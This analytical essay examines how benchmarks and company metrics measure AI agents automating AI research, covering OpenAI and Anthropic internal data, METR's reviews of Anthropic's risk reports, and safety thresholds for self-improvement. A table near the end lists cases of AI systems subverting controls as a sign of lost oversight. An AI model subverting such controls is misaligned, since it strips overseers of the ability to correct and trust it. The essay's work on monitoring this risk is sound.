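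This result seems to contradict TasteVal, where choosing experiments was Opus 5.5's strength. Rapid progress probably explains some of the difference, since Opus 4.5 was far below the experts in TasteVal. The tasks also differ in how much a small experiment shows about the final result. In *MLS-Bench*, the agent had to judge from a small model whether a method would work on a larger one, a common problem in real language-model research. TasteVal scores each submission directly on validation data that resemble the final test.

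The domain mix still affects the ranking on MLS-Bench. Opus 4.6 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by only 36.0 to 34.9, and each is ahead of the other in six domains. Removing either the robotics domain or the structured and causal reasoning domain would shrink the lead to about a tenth of a point or less. Replacing a few robotics tasks with language-model tasks could put Gemini first.

### Small samples and short-lived tasks

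InnovationEval and the shadow evaluations together cover three research questions. An agent that could answer 60% of such questions would still fail on all three about 6% of the time. The failures are good evidence that the tested agents weren't reliable, but three questions are too few to estimate well how often they would succeed on a larger set. All three questions were also difficult enough to lead to serious papers, while much of the daily work in an AI company may involve smaller questions.

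The results may also become outdated quickly. Scores on MLE-bench and RE-Bench rose steeply within about two years, and some of the agent faults seen in ResearchGym have already eased. GPT-5's progress in ResearchGym flattened after about nine hours. In TasteVal, only 21% of GPT-5's runs improved after 30 GPU-hours, compared with 43% of Fable 5.1's.

Those precedents come from tasks with a clear score, which developers can also use in training. Progress could be slower where nobody can grade thousands of attempts cheaply. However, Kirgis and colleagues note that the AI reviewers consistently rejected the agents' weak papers. Developers could use such reviewers' verdicts to train better research agents if the reviewers can also recognise good papers, but the shadow evaluations can't show this because neither paper was good.

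Progress on open-ended research is difficult to measure because a test of discovery loses its purpose once models learn the answer. Replication and Kaggle tasks stay usable for years, though with some risk of memorisation. By the time Epoch published its InnovationEval results, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had already learned the answer to the SDPO task. One of the two papers from the shadow evaluations is now public as well. Evaluators therefore need a steady supply of unpublished research, and each new set of questions may be easier or harder than the last.

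## What AI companies measure in their own research

Whether a suite has too many image tasks or too few replication tasks depends on what AI researchers do. Epoch AI has published a six-phase classification of that work, inspired by O*NET, a long-established system for describing jobs by their tasks. OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (September 2026) uses Epoch AI's classification to sort the work that the company's researchers give to coding agents.

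| Phase | Work it covers | Public tests that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | ResearchArena, where agents choose a question; TASTE, where models choose between proposals |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | ResearchGym, InnovationEval, TasteVal, MLS-Bench |
| Build | Code and datasets | Nearly every suite, and all of PaperBench Code-Dev |
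| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Most suites, but usually with short runs on one GPU |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, other people's work | PaperBenchX's validation marks, the shadow evaluations |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Papers that agents wrote in ResearchArena and the shadow evaluations |

A phase describes a task's form more than its domain, because a project on any subject can pass through all six phases. A suite could therefore match the subjects of real AI research perfectly and still consist almost entirely of building. The five suites counted earlier consist mostly of building, because their curators choose every problem and, in PaperBench, the paper also supplies the design.

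These suites cover less of the Run phase than they appear to, because they leave out large training runs and decisions about which team gets the hardware. Tests of decisions about what to continue are even rarer. The shadow evaluations tested such decisions indirectly, since the agent's worst mistakes included dropping its ambitious ideas too early.

### Tokens, hours and importance

OpenAI measured the phases by counting the tokens its agents produced. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the dominant category. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a very small share of the total.

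These figures are a poor reason to leave planning out of a suite, even though a suite with the same mix would contain almost none. They cover only work that people hand to agents, so a phase that researchers do themselves has a small share however important it is. Token counts also give more weight to work with long outputs. A decision to cancel a training run might take one sentence, while the code for that run takes thousands of lines.

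Anthropic instead weights tasks by human working time in its index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, also from September. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated each kind from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement).

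By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found and fixed the fault in a broken pipeline, tested the fix, then asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

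Working time is a more natural weight than tokens, but it too can understate the importance of planning. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for Epoch about their work and how much of it AI might take over. They spent relatively little time on high-level planning but considered it crucial to a project's productivity.

The interviewees also thought that engineering would be easier to automate than generating ideas. They rated writing prototypes, debugging and monitoring training runs as the easiest tasks to automate, and high-level planning and analysing results as the hardest. Detailed planning, improving efficiency and organising training across many machines fell in between. All eight expected automation over the next five years to concentrate on implementation.

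They disagreed about how far automation would go. Two expected agents to turn plain descriptions into working code and experiments within five years, which might automate half or more of their work. At the other extreme, one called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. The optimists were closer to right about implementation, because two years later agents in TasteVal were already turning plain descriptions into working code and experiments.

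Even accurate time weights go out of date as agents improve. In the earlier example of a project where half the work becomes ten times faster, that half shrinks from 50% of the working time to 9%, and work that agents can't do takes up most of the rest. OpenAI similarly expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become the main bottlenecks in its own research. A suite based on how researchers spent their time in 2024 would therefore give too much weight to coding if the aim is to identify what limits progress now.

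### Success by kind of work

In November, OpenAI published a second report under the main title *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents finish researchers' tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents in October completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The odds of success rose 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones.

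Success rates also varied widely by kind of work. Between August 1 and October 18, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. This 54-point gap is larger than GPT-5's 40-point gap between tabular and graph tasks on DeltaML-Bench. Udinmwen (2026), in a TechRadar article on the report, describes the inference tasks as complex, so they may simply have been harder.

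Owen's interviewees rated monitoring as one of the easier tasks to automate but warned that it might need high reliability, so a 79% success rate may not be enough. If an agent writes bad serving code, a test can catch it and the agent can try again, but a missed fault in a training run could waste days of computing. Agents may therefore be more useful in one kind of work than another even if their success rates are the same.

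OpenAI explained in September how it produced its earlier success rates. An AI agent judged the outcome of each task. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need, and excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome and data points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. These times are estimates of human effort, and an agent might take much more or less time. Fortune (2026) mistakenly describes one group as tasks that took agents four to eight hours.

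The two reports' figures aren't directly comparable because OpenAI updated its method for the November comparison, which counts only tasks that agents finished without intervention. In the September data, a task could count as successful even if a human helped, and more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over six months had needed at least one intervention.

Excluding uncertain outcomes could change the measured success rate a lot. If agents succeed in 46% of the tasks that the classifier can judge, and a quarter of all tasks have no clear outcome, the true success rate could be anywhere from 35% to 60%. Vague research questions are probably harder to judge than bug fixes, so the exclusion also favours work that is easy to check, much as the need for automatic grading does in public benchmarks. The classifier can also misjudge the remaining tasks. PaperBench's judge was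 least accurate when it graded code.

OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, which could have a large effect on the overall success rate. If agents did only two kinds of work, with constant success rates of 79% on monitoring and 25% on serving code, moving 43% of all tasks from serving code to monitoring would raise the overall rate by 23 points. The same agents would then show a gain as large as the reported improvement on two-to-four-hour tasks.

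The bias could go the other way if researchers responded to better agents by giving them harder problems, even ones that would take a person the same time. Separating the effect of better scores from that of a different mix of work would settle the question, but this requires the success rate and share of each kind of work in both months. Without those figures, the 46% is good evidence that agents do much more of this work unaided than they did in March, but it is a weak measure of how much the agents themselves improved.

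### Tasks from researchers' own sessions

Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026) built *ARE-bench* from tasks in real work, but gave every model the same ones. They recruited researchers who had used agents in their own projects, and collected the sessions and complete project folders. From a long session they picked one request, such as repairing a failed experiment or adding a table to a paper, and restored the files to their state when the request was made.

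The agent starts with the request, a summary of earlier instructions that still apply, and the restored folder. On average, the summary covers about ten earlier requests and the folder holds 41 files, including old drafts and failed attempts. The agent's work must then pass a hidden checklist, which any valid solution can satisfy. The 75 tasks have 1,173 checklist items, about 16 each.

One task was to repair a program called CylindFormer so that it could resume training. Two attempts got it running again, and in both the model learned from its data. One attempt passed all 20 checks. The other passed 16 because it had changed parts of the method that the project's reference paper required. A test of only whether the program ran would have given both attempts the same score.

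The main score is the share of tasks on which an agent passes every item. GPT-6.1-Sol scored 66.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 56.9%, while the other five models scored 40% or less. Requiring agents to pass every item lowers scores and widens the gaps between models. If each task had 16 independent items, an agent that passed 97% of items would complete 61% of tasks, and one that passed 92% would complete 26%. The models' average item pass rates differed by at most 13.1 points, but their scores for complete tasks differed by up to 40.4.

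Most of the difficulty came from requirements set by earlier instructions and existing files in the project. When Lin and colleagues checked only the requested output and general good practice, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and Kimi-K3 each completed about 69% of the tasks. When the researchers also checked the earlier requirements, the scores fell to 40.0%, 31.6% and 28.4%. Kaggle contests and most other public tasks start from a clean folder, so they can't measure this weakness or the differences it creates between models.

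ARE-bench divides research into seven stages: survey, design, data and environment, code, execution, analysis, and writing. A model's rank depends on which stages are tested. Kimi-K3 came third on code and last on writing, while Qwen3.8-Max came fourth overall and second on writing. Design and execution were among the three hardest stages for every model. The gap between the best and worst models was 35.8 points on design and 37.4 on execution, compared with 15.0 on data and environment, the easiest stage. A benchmark that tested only the easiest stage would have shown less than half the gap found on design or execution.

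The difficulty of execution may be consistent with OpenAI's 79% for monitoring runs. Executing an experiment can mean setting it up and getting it to work, which is a bigger job than spotting a fault in one already under way. ARE-bench also requires every check to pass. The two results suggest that "running experiments" covers more than one skill, with different success rates.

ARE-bench is still biased by what people delegate, because its tasks are ones that researchers chose to give an agent. Lin and colleagues kept only tasks of medium or high difficulty whose goals they could recover and whose outcomes they could check. The agent also doesn't choose the project's topic. The 75 tasks cover seven stages, with an average of about 11 per stage, so the exact rankings by stage are less reliable than the overall gap between the top two models and the rest.

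### Task sets and safety thresholds

The choice of tasks matters when a company compares its model with a safety threshold. Companies define these thresholds in terms of jobs or the pace of progress, so they need a way to infer either from test scores.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 sets its "High" threshold for self-improvement at the equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against a 2024 baseline. OpenAI's tests of GPT-5 that August included code changes from its own projects, subsets of MLE-bench and PaperBench, and 20 problems that had each delayed a major project at the company by at least a day. One threshold in Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 was based on the pace of AI progress, with a doubling as its example. The company tested Gemini 2.5 on RE-Bench, where most of the work is optimization.

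Anthropic's threshold concerns both research jobs and the pace of research, but its in-house suite included tasks on speeding up kernels, small language models and four-legged robots. The three companies used very different mixes of tasks to study similar questions. A model that improved only at optimization would have looked closer to the threshold on RE-Bench than on OpenAI's list of past obstacles.

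Some of the clearest early signs of saturation in Anthropic's suite came from the kernel and language-model training tasks, where agents tried to reduce running time. This fits the evidence on measurable tasks, and it meant that the suite lost much of its value before anyone could conclude that Claude could replace a researcher.

Anthropic has since turned to evidence from its own staff's work. In *When AI builds itself*, the company divides the work into engineering and research, and argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up development inside a company. In a newer test of judgement, Anthropic took points in real research sessions and compared the next step a model would take with the one the person chose. According to gentic.news, the best model's choice was better than the person's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

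That is a large gain in an ability that public suites rarely test, but choosing the next step is a smaller decision than choosing a project. The same report says Claude had a 76% success rate on Anthropic's hardest open-ended tasks in May 2026. But experts clearly rejected both of Claude Opus 4.8's papers in the shadow evaluations, which also tested open-ended research. "Open-ended" probably means something much narrower in Anthropic's data, such as a coding problem with no single right answer.

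In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, agents were finishing only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Both statements can be true because OpenAI's definition allows human direction and doesn't set a success rate.

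### Anthropic's risk reports in 2026

Anthropic's evaluation suite was saturated, so its February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff to conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace entry-level researchers. The private evidence included the internal suite, the survey and monitoring for signs of faster progress, and METR had access to some of it.

In its review that May, METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. It criticised the survey's sample size, the wording of its questions and their lack of detail. Even if 16 randomly chosen staff had all given the same answer, as many as one in six of their colleagues could plausibly disagree. METR also cited its earlier research on how badly people judge such effects. In a trial it published in 2025, experienced programmers believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools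 had made them 19% slower.

METR also objected that the overall argument did not account for how much a company's research could speed up before AI replaced anyone completely. Even a better survey about replacing entry-level staff would not have measured this, because the choice of question, like the choice of benchmark tasks, determines which risks the results can reveal.

By August, Anthropic was estimating how much AI sped up its research, and the public version of that month's risk report put the effect at less than a factor of 2. But Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, though it found a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two"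 would have informed readers better.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by then.

METR based its own estimate on eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's evaluators together worked the hours of roughly two and a half full-time employees. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and examined data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast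 as in the previous 19 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The estimate of real-world acceleration itself depends on a mix of benchmarks. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gave a lower estimate of 1.4. METR suggested this could be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. More runs of the same tests can't settle whether either explanation is right.

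METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If the effects of the different causes add together, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. METR's main conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats that conclusion as a sign that fully automated AI research might be less than a year away if the trend continues. That forecast holds only if the less well-specified parts of research speed up too, and the index provides little evidence about them.

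Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR took no payment for the work and could publish its overall conclusions, so its judgement is more independent than a company's own report. But readers still have to trust how METR weighed evidence that it says had several plausible interpretations.

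### Tracking automation without benchmarks

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures to fill such gaps. (Alan Chan of the research organisation GovAI is not the Chan of MLE-bench.) They note that existing benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and largely leave out generating and prioritising research ideas. Even a good benchmark shows only what agents can do in a test, not how far a company has changed the way it works. The table groups most of the proposed measures by what they could reveal.

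| Measure | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | Which work people still do themselves |
| Headcount, and the share of spending that goes on capital such as computers | Whether a company is replacing labour with AI |
| How a company divides its computing power | Which kinds of research are growing |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions, and lists of what AI systems have permission to do | Whether agents have moved from building to deciding |
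| Past reviews that missed defects, and cases of AI systems subverting controls | Whether people can still oversee the work |
| Staff surveys and controlled trials | How much AI changes people's productivity |

No single measure tracks automation perfectly, so Chan, Padarath and colleagues want companies to use several. They also recommend comparing safety research with capabilities research, because AI could speed up one more than the other. Governments could collect commercially sensitive figures in confidence and publish totals for the whole industry.

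The data companies have released show why one measure isn't enough. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent said Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much, according to gentic.news. METR estimated a factor of about 2 for the pace of model improvement. Staff may have overestimated the benefit, as the programmers in METR's trial did, or they may have been right about their output while much of the extra work added little to progress.

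METR researcher Thomas Kwa argues that growth in Anthropic's code output overstates how much faster its research is going, though this is his personal view and some colleagues dispute it. Suppose coding takes half of a project's time, the rest can't be sped up, and every project needs the same amount of code. Even instant coding could then only double the number of projects, and so the amount of useful code. If code output rises far more than that, staff must be producing code they would not previously have thought worth writing. Some of it may still be valuable, such as code to test an unlikely idea, but its value per line is lower.

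People may also struggle to keep up with the extra output. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint at Anthropic. Measuring how researchers spend their time would show this directly, while counting lines written would suggest uninterrupted progress.

OpenAI's figures on activity have the same weakness. By mid-August 2026, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for each workday of human labour, and the average reached 5.7 per researcher in October. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* objects that OpenAI has not shown that research output grew in proportion. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but the company had much more computing power than in 2025, so agents can't account for the whole increase.

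In OpenAI's November survey, which tried to put a value on agents, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. This captures benefits that a benchmark misses, such as help with small jobs throughout the day. But the trade was hypothetical, and the 101 respondents could not know how their teams would have coped. Interviewees also complained about agents' poor research judgement. They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex had helped generate important insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

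OpenAI also reports where its researchers direct their effort. According to EconoTimes, contributions classified as safety and alignment work rose 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area. This figure is a start on the comparison between safety and capabilities that Chan, Padarath and colleagues want. However, OpenAI attributes the rise to hiring, staff moving between teams and the aftermath of a security incident in July, so the figure doesn't show whether agents help safety researchers as much as they help others.

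A controlled trial could answer that question and also avoid the bias that arises when researchers delegate only the work they expect an agent to do well. A company would take tasks from all six phases and assign them at random to people with agents, people without agents, or agents alone. Independent experts could judge results that no program can score. Chan, Padarath and colleagues include randomised comparisons among their measures, but expect them to take much more effort than tests or surveys.
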